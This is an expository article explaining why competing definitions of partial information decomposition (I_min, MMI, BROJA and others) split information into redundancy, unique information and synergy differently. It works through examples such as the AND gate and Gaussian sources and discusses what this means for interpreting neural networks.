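# Why definitions of partial information decomposition disagree, and what that means for interpreting neural networks

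## The problem that partial information decomposition tries to solve

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method in information theory for dividing up the information that two or more variables, the sources, provide about another variable, the target. Some of that information may be available from every source, some from only one source, and some only from the sources together. Claude Shannon's information theory (1948) measures the total but has no formula for the split. Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced PID in 2010 to measure each part in bits, and researchers have since proposed many formulas that disagree on simple examples. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) counted at least 19 approaches and found no consensus on the best one.

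### Shannon's quantities

The entropy of a variable Y measures how uncertain its value is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the values y that Y can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in four has an entropy of 0.811 bit.

Mutual information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls when one learns another variable X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

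Here H(Y|X) is the average entropy left in Y once X is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

Conditional mutual information is the further fall that X1 brings to someone who already knows X2:

I(X1;Y|X2) = H(Y|X2) − H(Y|X1,X2).

The chain rule connects the two: I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X2;Y) + I(X1;Y|X2). None of these quantities can be negative.

### Two sources, four atoms

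Liardi and colleagues explain the gap in Shannon's theory with a message sent in two letters. If one letter contains the encrypted text and the other contains the instructions for decrypting it, a reader learns nothing about the message from either letter alone but can read all of it with both. If both letters contain the same plain text, either one is enough. Mutual information has no separate terms for these two effects, which can occur together in real systems.

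PID gives each effect its own term, or atom. With two sources X1 and X2 and a target Y, there are four atoms: the redundancy R, which either source provides alone; the unique information U1, which only X1 provides; the unique information U2, which only X2 provides; and the synergy S, which requires both sources together. In each of the following examples, only one atom is nonzero. If X1 and X2 are both copies of a fair bit Y, R is 1 bit. If X1 is a copy of a fair bit Y and X2 is a constant, U1 is 1 bit. If X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and Y is their exclusive-or (XOR), which equals 1 when the two differ, S is 1 bit.

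Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, define the atoms by which mutual informations they belong to:

| Atom | Part of I(X1;Y) | Part of I(X2;Y) | Part of I(X1,X2;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | yes | yes | yes |
| U1 | yes | no | yes |
| U2 | no | yes | yes |
| S | no | no | yes |

Reading down the columns gives three equations:

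I(X1;Y) = R + U1

I(X2;Y) = R + U2

I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

Subtracting the second from the third gives I(X1;Y|X2) = U1 + S. Williams and Beer (2011) pointed out in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* that conditioning on X2, a common way to "control for" it, removes the redundancy from I(X1;Y) but also adds the synergy.

People who study neural networks want the split because a network spreads information over many units, and high mutual information between two units and an output does not show whether the units duplicate or complement each other. Losing one unit destroys the synergistic information but leaves the redundant information intact. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose synergy as the test of whether a system's behaviour is "emergent". Three other 2026 papers apply information decomposition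 to attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between positions in a text (*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*); to models that take in both images and text (*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*); and to the reasoning of language models (*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*).

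### One missing number

The joint distribution of the variables determines the three mutual informations on the left of the equations, but the four atoms on the right are unknown. Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, as two examples show.

In the first system, X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and the target is the pair of them, Y = (X1,X2). In the second, a, b and c are independent fair bits, the sources are X1 = (a,b) and X2 = (a,c), and the target is Y = (a, b XOR c). Both systems have I(X1;Y) = 1, I(X2;Y) = 1 and I(X1,X2;Y) = 2, yet most people would describe them differently. In the first, each source seems to contribute its own bit, so U1 = U2 = 1, though some dispute this reading. In the second, both sources hold a, and only the two together give b XOR c, so R = S = 1. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) also treats this as the natural reading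 of the second system. To tell the two systems apart, a definition has to use more of the joint distribution than the three mutual informations.

One further number is enough, however. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, pointed out that a formula for any one of the atoms determines the others. Given R, the first equation yields U1, the second yields U2 and the third yields S. Given U1, the first equation yields R and the rest follows as before. Given S, one adds the first two equations and subtracts the third:

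R − S = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I(X1,X2;Y).

The right-hand side contains only Shannon quantities, so a value for S determines R. A formula for unique information must meet an extra condition, because U1 and U2 have to give the same value of R. This means I(X1;Y) − U1 must equal I(X2;Y) − U2 for every distribution.

The equations also settle how two definitions can differ on the same data. Suppose that one definition gives a redundancy δ bits higher than another. The first equation then forces U1 down by δ, and the second forces U2 down by δ. In the third equation R + U1 + U2 has fallen by δ in total, so S must rise by δ. A change of definition therefore moves the atoms (R, U1, U2, S) along a single direction:

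(+1, −1, −1, +1).

If one definition finds more redundancy in a given system than another does, it must therefore also find more synergy, by exactly the same amount, and the total unique information must be smaller by the sum of the two increases. This is odd if one thinks of redundancy and synergy as opposites.

The difference R − S is the same under every definition and equals the co-information, C. Because C needs no choice of definition, researchers used its sign long before PID existed, reading a positive value as redundancy and a negative one as synergy. Much of the literature instead uses interaction information, which for three variables is C with the opposite sign (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011, *Multivariate information measures*). Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, objected that C gives only the difference between redundancy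 and synergy. It is zero in both of the two-bit systems above, although one of them, on the natural reading, contains a full bit of each.

With three sources, even the sign of the interaction information no longer distinguishes synergy from redundancy. Williams and Beer compared two targets. The first is the parity of three independent bits, so only all three sources together reveal anything about it. The second is a target that all three sources copy. The interaction information is +1 bit in both cases, although the first looks like pure synergy and the second like pure redundancy.

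### The range that non-negative atoms allow

A negative amount of information is hard to interpret, so many definitions aim to keep every atom at zero or above. Others deliberately allow negative atoms. Their atoms still move along the same direction, but the limits that follow do not apply to them.

Each atom contributes one limit on R. U1 = I(X1;Y) − R is non-negative only if R is at most I(X1;Y), and U2 likewise requires R to be at most I(X2;Y). S = R − C is non-negative only if R is at least C. Together with R ≥ 0 this gives

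max(0, C) ≤ R ≤ min(I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y)).

Van Santen and colleagues credit this observation to Goodwell and Kumar. Every value in the interval yields four non-negative atoms that satisfy all three equations, so these constraints cannot rule out any value in the interval.

The width of this admissible range shows how much the choice of definition can matter. By the chain rule, I(X1;Y) − C = I(X1;Y|X2), and I(X2;Y) − C = I(X2;Y|X1). If C is zero or negative, the range starts at zero and its width is the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y); the two conditional quantities are then at least as large. If C is positive, the range starts at C and its width is the smaller of I(X1;Y|X2) and I(X2;Y|X1), which now lie below the unconditional ones. In both cases

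width = min( I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y), I(X1;Y|X2), I(X2;Y|X1) ).

The width is zero, and all non-negative definitions agree, if and only if one source carries no information about the target by itself or adds none to the other source. All three example systems above meet this condition. In the XOR system, neither source carries information about the target by itself. In the system of two copies, neither source adds any to the other. In the third system, one source is a constant, which carries no information and adds none. The choice of definition therefore makes no difference in these textbook examples of redundancy, unique information and synergy.

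Van Santen and colleagues give a mild case. The target is a fair bit, and each source is a copy of it that is flipped with probability 0.1, independently of the other source. Each source then carries 0.531 bit about the target, and C is 0.320 bit. Every non-negative definition therefore gives some redundancy, with R between 0.320 and 0.531 bit, but the synergy can be anywhere from zero to 0.211 bit.

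A few conclusions hold across the whole range. Synergy is at least |C| if C is negative, and redundancy is at least C if C is positive. The source with the higher mutual information has at least as much unique information as the difference between the two mutual information values. Whether the weaker source has any unique information depends on the definition, unless the range has zero width.

### The AND gate

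The AND gate is the standard small example with a wide range. X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, and Y is 1 only if both are 1.

Y is 1 with probability 1/4, so H(Y) = 0.811 bit. The two inputs together determine Y, so I(X1,X2;Y) is also 0.811 bit. X1 alone is 0 half the time, which makes Y certainly 0, and 1 the other half, which leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1. The remaining entropy is therefore 0.5 bit on average, and I(X1;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bit. By symmetry, I(X2;Y) is also 0.311 bit. The co-information is 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.811 = −0.189 bit after rounding, and each conditional mutual information is 0.5 bit.

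R may therefore lie anywhere from 0 to 0.311, and S anywhere from 0.189 to 0.5. At the two ends the atoms, in bits, are:

| | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest redundancy | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Largest redundancy | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, most of the information is unique and 23% is synergistic. In the second row, none is unique and 62% is synergistic. The AND gate is therefore "mainly synergistic" according to the second row but not the first.

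The argument for R = 0 is that the inputs are independent, which suggests that they have nothing in common to share. The argument for R = 0.311 is that X1 and X2 have exactly the same statistical relation to Y. Someone betting on Y does equally well with either input, so neither seems to offer anything that the other lacks. Bertschinger and colleagues built their account of unique information on this kind of reasoning. Van Santen and colleagues consider both values defensible, because the Shannon quantities don't show whether the 0.311 bit in one input is the same content as the 0.311 bit in the other. The dispute is over what it means for two variables to provide "the same" information, and in particular whether independent variables can do so.

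### Axioms, the lattice and more than two sources

Williams and Beer chose redundancy as the quantity to define, and most later authors have followed them. A redundancy function, I∩, assigns a number of bits to the information about Y that several groups of sources A1, ..., Ak have in common, where a group may be a single source or several taken jointly. Williams and Beer required three properties, now known as their axioms:

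- **Symmetry:** the order of the groups makes no difference.
- **Self-redundancy:** for a single group, I∩(A;Y) is the mutual information I(A;Y).
- **Monotonicity:** adding a further group never increases the redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new group contains one already on the list.

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) show in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* that redundancy therefore cannot exceed the mutual information of any group on the list, because removing all the other groups can only raise the redundancy. It also cannot be negative, because adding the empty group, which carries no information, makes it zero, and adding a group cannot raise it.

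For two sources, the axioms thus keep R, U1 and U2 from going negative, but they don't do the same for S. For example, a rule that sets R to zero for every pair of separate sources satisfies all three axioms but gives a synergy of −0.320 bit for the two noisy copies above. Local positivity, the requirement that no atom be negative, is therefore a separate condition. Matthias and colleagues treat symmetry, self-redundancy and the "unchanged" half of monotonicity as part of what redundancy means, but make the "never increases" half optional because some published definitions violate it.

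Monotonicity also reduces the number of cases a redundancy function has to cover. If one group in a collection contains another, removing the larger group doesn't change the function's value. This leaves only the collections in which no group contains another. With two sources there are four: {1}{2}, {1}, {2} and {12}, where {12} stands for X1 and X2 taken jointly. Williams and Beer arranged these collections in an order called the redundancy lattice. One collection lies below another if every group in the higher one contains some group in the lower one. {1}{2} is at the bottom, {12} is at the top, and {1} and {2} are between them, with neither above the other.

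The value of I∩ at a point of the lattice includes all the information available at the points below it. The atom at each point is the information that point adds. Möbius inversion finds the atoms by working up the lattice, subtracting the atoms below each point from the value of I∩ there. For two sources, the atom at {1}{2} is R. The atom at {1} is I(X1;Y) − R, which is U1, and {2} gives U2 in the same way. The atom at {12} is I(X1,X2;Y) − R − U1 − U2, which is S.

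With three sources, mixed atoms appear. The atom at {1}{23} is information that one can get either from X1 alone or from X2 and X3 jointly, but not from X2 or X3 alone. Subtraction gives it as

I∩({1}{23}) − I∩({1}{2}) − I∩({1}{3}) + I∩({1}{2}{3}),

with the target left out of the notation. The last term comes back with a plus sign because the two terms before it both include the information that all three sources share.

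For n sources, the number of atoms is two less than the nth term of the Dedekind numbers, a sequence from combinatorics that grows faster than exponentially. There are only 2ⁿ − 1 Shannon equations, one for each non-empty set of sources.

| Sources | Atoms | Equations | Numbers the definition must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 | 151 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 | 7,548 |

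For eight sources there are more than 5 × 10²² atoms. Riedl and Rosas regard the full decomposition as intractable for six or more variables, which rules it out for a network with hundreds of attention heads. One workaround they list is to decompose many small subsets of the variables and aggregate the results. If each subset is a pair of sources with a single target, the two-source equations apply to each, and the definition has to supply one missing number per pair.

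## Definitions based on minimum information and on optimisation

The simplest way to supply the missing number is to compare how much information each source provides about the target and count the smaller amount as redundancy. Williams and Beer compared the sources separately for each value of the target and called the result I_min. Minimum mutual information (MMI) compares them once, for the target as a whole. A third definition, BROJA, named after the initials of Bertschinger and his co-authors, starts from unique information, which it finds by solving an optimisation problem. All three give the AND gate a redundancy of 0.311 bit, but they can disagree when the sources are informative about different values of the target.

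### I_min

Mutual information is an average over the values of the target, so two sources can have equal mutual information and still be informative about different values. Williams and Beer therefore start from the specific information that a source X gives about a single target value y:

I(Y=y; X) = Σ p(x|y) [ log₂ 1/p(y) − log₂ 1/p(y|x) ],

where the sum runs over the values x. The term log₂ 1/p(y) is the surprise of y, which is large for improbable values. The bracket is the amount by which seeing x lowers that surprise, and it is negative if x makes y less likely. The specific information itself is never negative, and its average over all target values is I(X;Y).

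I_min takes the smaller specific information for each target value and then averages:

I_min = Σ p(y) min( I(Y=y; X1), I(Y=y; X2) ).

In the AND gate, Y = 1 has probability 1/4. X1 is then always 1, and seeing X1 = 1 raises the probability of Y = 1 to 1/2. The surprise falls from 2 bits to 1, so the specific information is 1 bit. Y = 0 has probability 3/4. In two cases out of three it occurs with X1 = 0, which makes Y = 0 certain and removes its whole surprise of 0.415 bit. In the remaining case it occurs with X1 = 1, which lowers the probability of Y = 0 to 1/2 and adds 0.585 bit of surprise. The specific information about Y = 0 is therefore 2/3 × 0.415 − 1/3 × 0.585 = 0.082 bit. X2 gives the same two numbers, so the minimum changes nothing:

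I_min = 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.082 = 0.311 bit.

The minimum does matter in an example that Williams and Beer used themselves. Y is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. X1 is 1 when Y = 2 and 0 otherwise, while X2 is 1 when Y = 1 and 0 otherwise. X1 therefore settles whether Y is 2, and X2 settles whether Y is 1. The specific information, in bits, is:

| Target value | From X1 | From X2 | Smaller of the two |
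|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 1.585 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Average | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.585 |

I_min gives 0.585 bit of redundancy, 0.333 bit of unique information for each source, and 0.333 bit of synergy. Williams and Beer attribute the redundancy to the fact that either source narrows three possibilities to two or fewer. They attribute the synergy to the value 0, which an observer can confirm only by seeing both sources.

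### Minimum mutual information

MMI skips the specific information and compares the totals:

R = min( I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y) ).

MMI differs from I_min only in the order of the two operations. I_min takes the minimum over sources for each target value and then averages, while MMI averages first and then takes the minimum. The minimum of the averages is never lower than the average of the minima, so MMI never gives less redundancy than I_min. The two agree when one source is at most as informative as the other about every target value, as in the AND gate, where the sources tie on both values. In the three-valued example MMI gives 0.918 bit, because it does not depend on which values the sources are informative about.

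This is the upper end of the admissible range, so in every system MMI gives the most redundancy, and with it the most synergy, that non-negative atoms allow. If X1 is the more informative source, the atoms are:

R = I(X2;Y)

U1 = I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y)

U2 = 0

S = I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y)

Under MMI, the less informative source never has any unique information. Synergy is the information the two sources together provide about the target beyond what the more informative source provides alone. When a system appears "highly synergistic" in an MMI analysis, part of that result may come from the definition.

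### The decision problem behind BROJA

Bertschinger and colleagues define unique information by its use in making decisions. They imagine two agents, one who sees X1 and one who sees X2. Each chooses an action, and the reward depends on that action and on the value of Y, which neither agent can see. Both know how probable each value of Y is and how their own source depends on Y, and both choose the action with the highest expected reward. X1 has unique information about Y if, for at least one set of actions and rewards, the agent who sees X1 has a higher expected reward than the other agent.

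In the three-valued example, suppose each agent earns 1 point for correctly stating whether Y is 2. The agent who sees X1 is always right. The agent who sees X2 knows the answer when X2 = 1 but otherwise has to guess between 0 and 2, and so earns 2/3 of a point on average. If the question is instead whether Y is 1, the agent who sees X2 does better. By this test both sources have unique information, although MMI assigns them none.

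The test shows whether unique information exists but not how much. To measure the amount, Bertschinger and colleagues assume that unique information depends only on the two source-target marginals, which are the joint distribution of X1 and Y and the joint distribution of X2 and Y. They base this on the fact that an agent's best expected reward depends only on the probabilities of the target values and the conditional distribution of that agent's source given the target. How X1 and X2 behave jointly makes no difference, because no agent sees both. Redundancy equals I(X1;Y) − U1, so it too can depend only on these marginals. Synergy is the only atom that can depend on the full joint distribution.

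Many joint distributions of X1, X2 and Y can share the same two marginals. Let Δ be the set of all of them, including the true one. A definition that obeys the assumption must give the same U1 for every distribution q in Δ. For each q the Shannon equations still require U1 + S = I_q(X1;Y|X2), where the subscript means that q replaces the true distribution. If S can't be negative, U1 can't exceed I_q(X1;Y|X2) for any q in the set. BROJA gives U1 the largest value that this allows:

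U1 = min I_q(X1;Y|X2), over all q in Δ.

The remaining atoms follow from the equations. The distribution that minimises I_q(X1;Y|X2) also minimises I_q(X2;Y|X1), because the two quantities differ by a constant on Δ. Calculating U2 first therefore gives the same redundancy.

The redundancy is also non-negative. It equals the largest co-information of any distribution in Δ, and Δ always contains a distribution in which the sources are independent given Y. The co-information of that distribution is the mutual information between its sources, which is at least zero.

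BROJA thus gives the least redundancy and the least synergy of all non-negative definitions that obey the assumption about marginals, whereas MMI gives the most. I_min and the measure of Harder and colleagues also obey the assumption, so they always lie between the two. Harder and colleagues' measure takes the prediction about Y from each value of one source and finds the closest match among mixtures of the predictions from the other source's values. Bertschinger and colleagues showed that this measure and BROJA find zero redundancy in exactly the same cases, and likewise for zero unique information. The two measures differ in some intermediate cases, such as when the target is the sum of one die and two, three or four times another, and the dice are partly correlated.

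Bertschinger and colleagues justify giving unique information the largest value allowed by arguing that synergy is a property of the joint behaviour of all three variables, so the source-target marginals alone should never be enough to prove that it exists. Among the definitions that obey their assumption, only BROJA meets this condition. It does so because, for every pair of marginals, Δ contains a distribution to which BROJA assigns no synergy.

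In the three-valued example the target determines both sources, so only the true distribution has the right marginals and there is nothing to minimise over. The three definitions spread across the whole admissible range, with atoms in bits:

| | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 0.252 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| I_min | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| MMI | 0.918 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |

This system is 42% synergistic under MMI and has no synergy under BROJA. The BROJA result is somewhat awkward because confirming that Y is 0 requires both sources, which Williams and Beer counted as synergy.

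### The Blackwell order

BROJA gives X1 no unique information exactly when an agent who sees X2 can imitate X1. To imitate X1, the agent takes the observed value of X2 and draws a substitute value for X1 from some fixed probability table λ(x1|x2), without looking at Y. The imitation succeeds if the substitute depends on the target exactly as the real X1 does:

p(x1|y) = Σ λ(x1|x2) p(x2|y), summed over x2, for all x1 and y.

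The conditional distribution p(x1|y) is the channel from the target to X1. This channel is a garbling of the channel to X2 if a table of probabilities for converting values of X2 into values of X1 can reproduce p(x1|y). For example, let X1 be a copy of a fair bit Y that noise flips with probability 0.2, and X2 a copy that noise flips with probability 0.1. Randomly flipping X2 with probability 0.125 gives a bit that differs from Y with probability 0.2, just like X1.

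An agent who can imitate X1 can follow any strategy that uses X1 and expect the same reward, so X1 never gives an advantage. The statistician David Blackwell proved the converse, that if X1 gives no advantage in any decision problem, a suitable table exists. This ranking of sources is called the Blackwell order. It is partial because each of two sources may be better for some decisions, as in the three-valued example.

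If the agent's table works, one can build a joint distribution in which X1 is the garbled version of X2. This distribution has the right marginals, so it belongs to Δ. In it, X1 adds no information about Y beyond what X2 provides, so I_q(X1;Y|X2) is zero. The minimum that BROJA takes over Δ is therefore also zero.

Comparing mutual informations is a weaker test than checking whether one source is a garbling of the other. A garbling never has more mutual information with the target than the original, but a source with less mutual information need not be a garbling. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, points out that a channel that never carries more information than another, whatever the distribution of the target, can still be better for some decision. MMI would assign no unique information to a source with such a channel.

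In the AND gate, the two channels are identical because each input is certain to be 1 if Y = 1 and is 1 with probability 1/3 if Y = 0. Either agent can imitate the other's source by passing on the observed value unchanged. Both unique informations are therefore zero, the redundancy is 0.311 bit and the synergy is 0.5 bit.

The minimisation gives the same result. The marginals leave one free parameter, the probability t that both inputs are 1 while Y = 0. In the real AND gate t is zero, but the marginals allow any value up to 1/4.

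| t | Probability that X1 = X2 | I_q(X1;Y\|X2), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the real gate) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/8 | 0.75 | 0.156 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

At the minimum the two inputs always agree, so the second adds nothing to the first.

Non-negative definitions that obey the assumption about marginals must agree when the two channels are identical, as they are for the AND gate, because BROJA's unique information is an upper bound on theirs and is zero in this case. A non-negative definition can therefore give the AND gate less than 0.311 bit of redundancy only if it depends on the relation between the sources. Goodwell and Kumar's modification of MMI does, and according to Liardi and colleagues it sets redundancy to zero whenever the sources are independent. The AND gate's inputs are independent, so its redundancy is zero, the lowest admissible value, instead of 0.311 bit, the highest.

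### Gaussian variables and the popularity of MMI

Adam Barrett introduced MMI for Gaussian systems when work on PID dealt only with discrete variables. He showed that I_min, BROJA and the measure of Harder and colleagues all reduce to MMI for two Gaussian sources and a scalar Gaussian target.

The Blackwell order explains why. With all three variables scaled to a variance of 1, let ρ1 and ρ2 be the correlations of X1 and X2 with Y, where |ρ1| > |ρ2|. An agent who sees X1 can multiply it by ρ2/ρ1 and add independent Gaussian noise to bring the variance back to 1. The result has the same correlation with Y as X2 does. The source with the weaker correlation is therefore always a garbling of the other, so BROJA assigns it no unique information. BROJA then coincides with MMI, and any measure that lies between the two must equal both.

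Each mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). If ρ1 = 0.6 and ρ2 = 0.5, X1 has 0.322 bit about the target and X2 has 0.208 bit. The correlation between the sources affects only the synergy:

| Correlation between X1 and X2 | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.208 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.357 |
| 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.139 |
| 0.83 | 0.208 | 0.114 | 0 | 0 |

The assumption about marginals implies that two uncorrelated Gaussian sources have the same redundancy as two strongly correlated ones. This may surprise readers who expect redundancy to measure overlap between the sources themselves.

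Barrett's result made MMI attractive for continuous data. Researchers who treated their recordings as approximately Gaussian could calculate every atom from a covariance matrix, without an optimisation, and three competing definitions would have given the same answer. Varley (2024), in *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information*, calls MMI by far the most popular choice in integrated information decomposition (ΦID), an extension of PID to several targets that is used on time series. Researchers have used MMI in ΦID to analyse brain recordings from macaques and humans and to study patients under anaesthesia or with brain injuries.

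However, the agreement depends on the target being a single number. In a time series, the target is usually the joint next state of both variables. One source may then be better at predicting the first component and the other at predicting the second, so neither source can replace the other. MMI still gives the weaker source no unique information, while BROJA may give both sources some. Venkatesh and Schamberg proposed a different measure for Gaussian targets with several components, based on how far each source is from being able to replace the other. An analyst who uses Barrett's result to justify MMI therefore has to check that the target is a single number.

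### Objections and replies

Harder and colleagues objected that I_min finds redundancy where the sources have nothing in common. If the target is a pair of independent bits and each source is one of them, I_min gives a full bit of redundancy. *Non-Negative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Mages, Anastasiadi and Rohner, 2024) summarises the objection as a failure to distinguish the same information from the same amount of information. The objection also applies to MMI, which compares only the total information each source has about the target, so it can count information about different parts of the target as redundant. BROJA avoids this problem. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that if a system consists of two independent subsystems, each of its BROJA atoms is the sum of the corresponding atoms of the subsystems.

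Defenders of redundancy between independent sources reply that a pair of bits is also a single variable with four values, so the target has no separate parts for the sources to divide between them. Liardi and colleagues cite the related argument that independent sources have something in common because they can rule out some of the same target values. These arguments support some redundancy in the example but don't show that it should be a whole bit. They also support MMI less than I_min, because MMI doesn't take individual target values into account.

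Varley shows how this problem affects time series. In one system, two unconnected bits each flip at every step. Their present state provides 2 bits of information about their joint next state, 1 bit from each. In a second system, two bits keep their parity from step to step but are otherwise random, so together they provide 1 bit about the next state, and neither provides any alone. MMI assigns 1 bit of synergy to both systems. An older measure takes the information the whole provides about its future and subtracts the information each part provides about its own future. It gives 0 bits for the first system and 1 bit for the second. BROJA also assigns no synergy to the first system and 1 bit to the second.

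Varley then tested 1,000 pairs of brain regions in scans of one person. Shifting the regions' signals in time relative to each other broke the link between them but preserved each region's dependence on its own past. In many pairs, breaking the link raised the MMI synergy. The rise was greatest in the pairs that had been most strongly connected, and the change in synergy had a correlation of 0.97 with the original mutual information. Varley concluded that researchers should probably stop using MMI in its current form. We can't tell from one person's scans how often this happens in general, but the two-bit example doesn't depend on data.

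MMI synergy has a plain meaning, as Varley partly concedes. It is the information that the sources together provide about the target beyond what the most informative single source provides. Two unconnected sources can have high MMI synergy, because predicting both of their futures requires knowing both sources, so it is misleading to treat high MMI synergy as evidence that the sources interact.

BROJA calculates the unique information of an AND gate's inputs from a minimising distribution in which the inputs always agree, although they are independent. According to Liardi and colleagues, several authors think this artificial correlation inflates the redundancy. The reply is that BROJA uses the distribution only to show that the same source-target marginals could arise in a system where the second input adds nothing to the first, and doesn't claim that the inputs are correlated. Among non-negative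 definitions that obey the assumption about marginals, BROJA gives the lowest possible redundancy. Anyone who finds 0.311 bit too high for the AND gate must therefore reject that assumption or accept negative atoms.

This dispute reflects a distinction that Harder and colleagues drew between source redundancy, which comes from correlation between the sources, and mechanistic redundancy, which comes from the way the target depends on them. The AND gate's redundancy is entirely mechanistic, and BROJA counts it because the two inputs are equally useful for every decision about Y. A positive BROJA value therefore doesn't establish that two components carry copies of the same signal, which is a question about source redundancy.

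Robin Ince, who proposed a rival definition, considered the decision problem too restrictive because the two agents never affect each other. He extended the setting to games and found cases in which the advantage from a source depends on more than the source-target marginals. A simple bet on the AND gate shows how this can happen. Suppose that each player bets that the output equals their own input, and wins only if they are right and the other player is wrong. With the real gate, the player who sees X1 wins one time in four, when X1 = 0 and X2 = 1. In a distribution with the same source-target marginals but inputs that always agree, that player never wins.

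The decision problem makes the assumption about marginals easier to understand but does not prove it. Its restrictiveness can be defended on the grounds that this player profits from a difference between the two sources and not only from knowledge of the target, so the game measures something other than information about Y. But this defence works only if the relation between the sources is irrelevant to unique information, which is the point in dispute.

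Bertschinger and colleagues had also criticised I_min because a more detailed target can lower the redundancy, as if the sources shared less when there was more to know. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) found that redundancy can fall in the same way under their own measure, BROJA. MMI does not have this defect, because a more detailed target cannot lower either of the two mutual informations it compares.

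### More than two sources

I_min and MMI extend to any number of sources by taking the minimum over all of them, and their atoms stay non-negative. BROJA doesn't extend this way, because Rauh and colleagues proved that no non-negative decomposition on the redundancy lattice agrees with it for every pair of sources. BROJA can still be used to calculate the unique information of one source relative to all the others taken jointly. Bertschinger and colleagues showed that this quantity never increases when more sources are added to the comparison.

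Two later proposals carry the Blackwell order over to larger systems. Kolchinsky (2022), in *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition*, borrows from set theory, where the intersection of several sets is the largest set that all of them contain. Redundancy becomes the most information about Y that any variable Q can have if Q is a garbling of every source:

R = max I(Q;Y), over all Q that are garblings of X1, ..., Xn.

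The maximising Q also shows what the shared information is about, which the other definitions do not. In the AND gate Q can be either input, so the redundancy is again 0.311 bit. In the three-valued example only a constant is a garbling of both sources, so the redundancy is zero. Kolchinsky defines synergy separately, by a minimisation that gives the same value as BROJA, and rejects the rule that would relate synergy to redundancy, so the parts need not add up to the total. In the three-valued example each source has 0.918 bit of unique information, or 1.837 bits in all, but the two sources together have only 1.585 bits about the target.

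Mages and colleagues preserve the sum by treating one target value at a time, as Williams and Beer did. For each value y, they replace the target with the yes-or-no question of whether Y equals y. Each way of answering from a source has a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate, and the achievable pairs of rates form a region in the plane. For a yes-or-no question, one source is a garbling of another exactly when its region lies inside the other's. Mages and colleagues compute redundancy from the overlap of the regions and average it over the target values.

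When the regions are nested for every target value, the measure equals I_min, as in the AND gate and the three-valued example. When they cross, it can distinguish information that I_min would count as the same because the amounts are equal. In the classification by Liardi and colleagues, only I_min, MMI and this measure guarantee non-negative atoms for three or more sources. All three violate independent identity, the requirement that two independent sources share no information about a target that is just the pair of them.

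## Pointwise and dependency-based definitions

I_min, MMI and BROJA all give the AND gate 0.311 bit of redundancy, but four other definitions give values from 0.082 to 0.561 bit. Three of them, I_ccs, I_pm and I_sx, assign a redundancy to each outcome and then average, which can make atoms negative. The fourth, I_dep, gives non-negative atoms for two-source systems, but its unique information depends on how the sources relate to each other.

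### Pointwise mutual information

An outcome is one combination of values of all the variables. Mutual information is an average over outcomes, and the pointwise mutual information is what a single outcome contributes to it:

i(x;y) = log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ].

Pointwise information is positive if seeing x makes the y that occurred more likely, and negative if it makes it less likely. A forecast of rain on a day that stays dry has negative pointwise information, even if the forecasts are useful on average. Researchers call negative values misinformation, without implying intent to deceive. The average over all outcomes is I(X;Y), which is never negative.

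In the AND gate each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4. The last row is the local co-information, i(x1;y) + i(x2;y) − i(x1,x2;y), and all values are in bits:

| | Both inputs 0 | Only X2 is 1 | Only X1 is 1 | Both inputs 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i(x1;y) | 0.415 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 1 | 0.311 |
| i(x2;y) | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 1 | 0.311 |
| i(x1,x2;y) | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 2 | 0.811 |
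| Local co-information | 0.415 | −0.585 | −0.585 | 0 | −0.189 |

When X1 = 0 and X2 = 1, the output is 0. X1 = 0 alone determines this output, but X2 = 1 is misleading because observing it lowers the probability of 0 from 3/4 to 1/2.

The three PID equations also hold for each outcome separately, with pointwise atoms that average to the ordinary ones. The equations still leave one number undetermined for each outcome.

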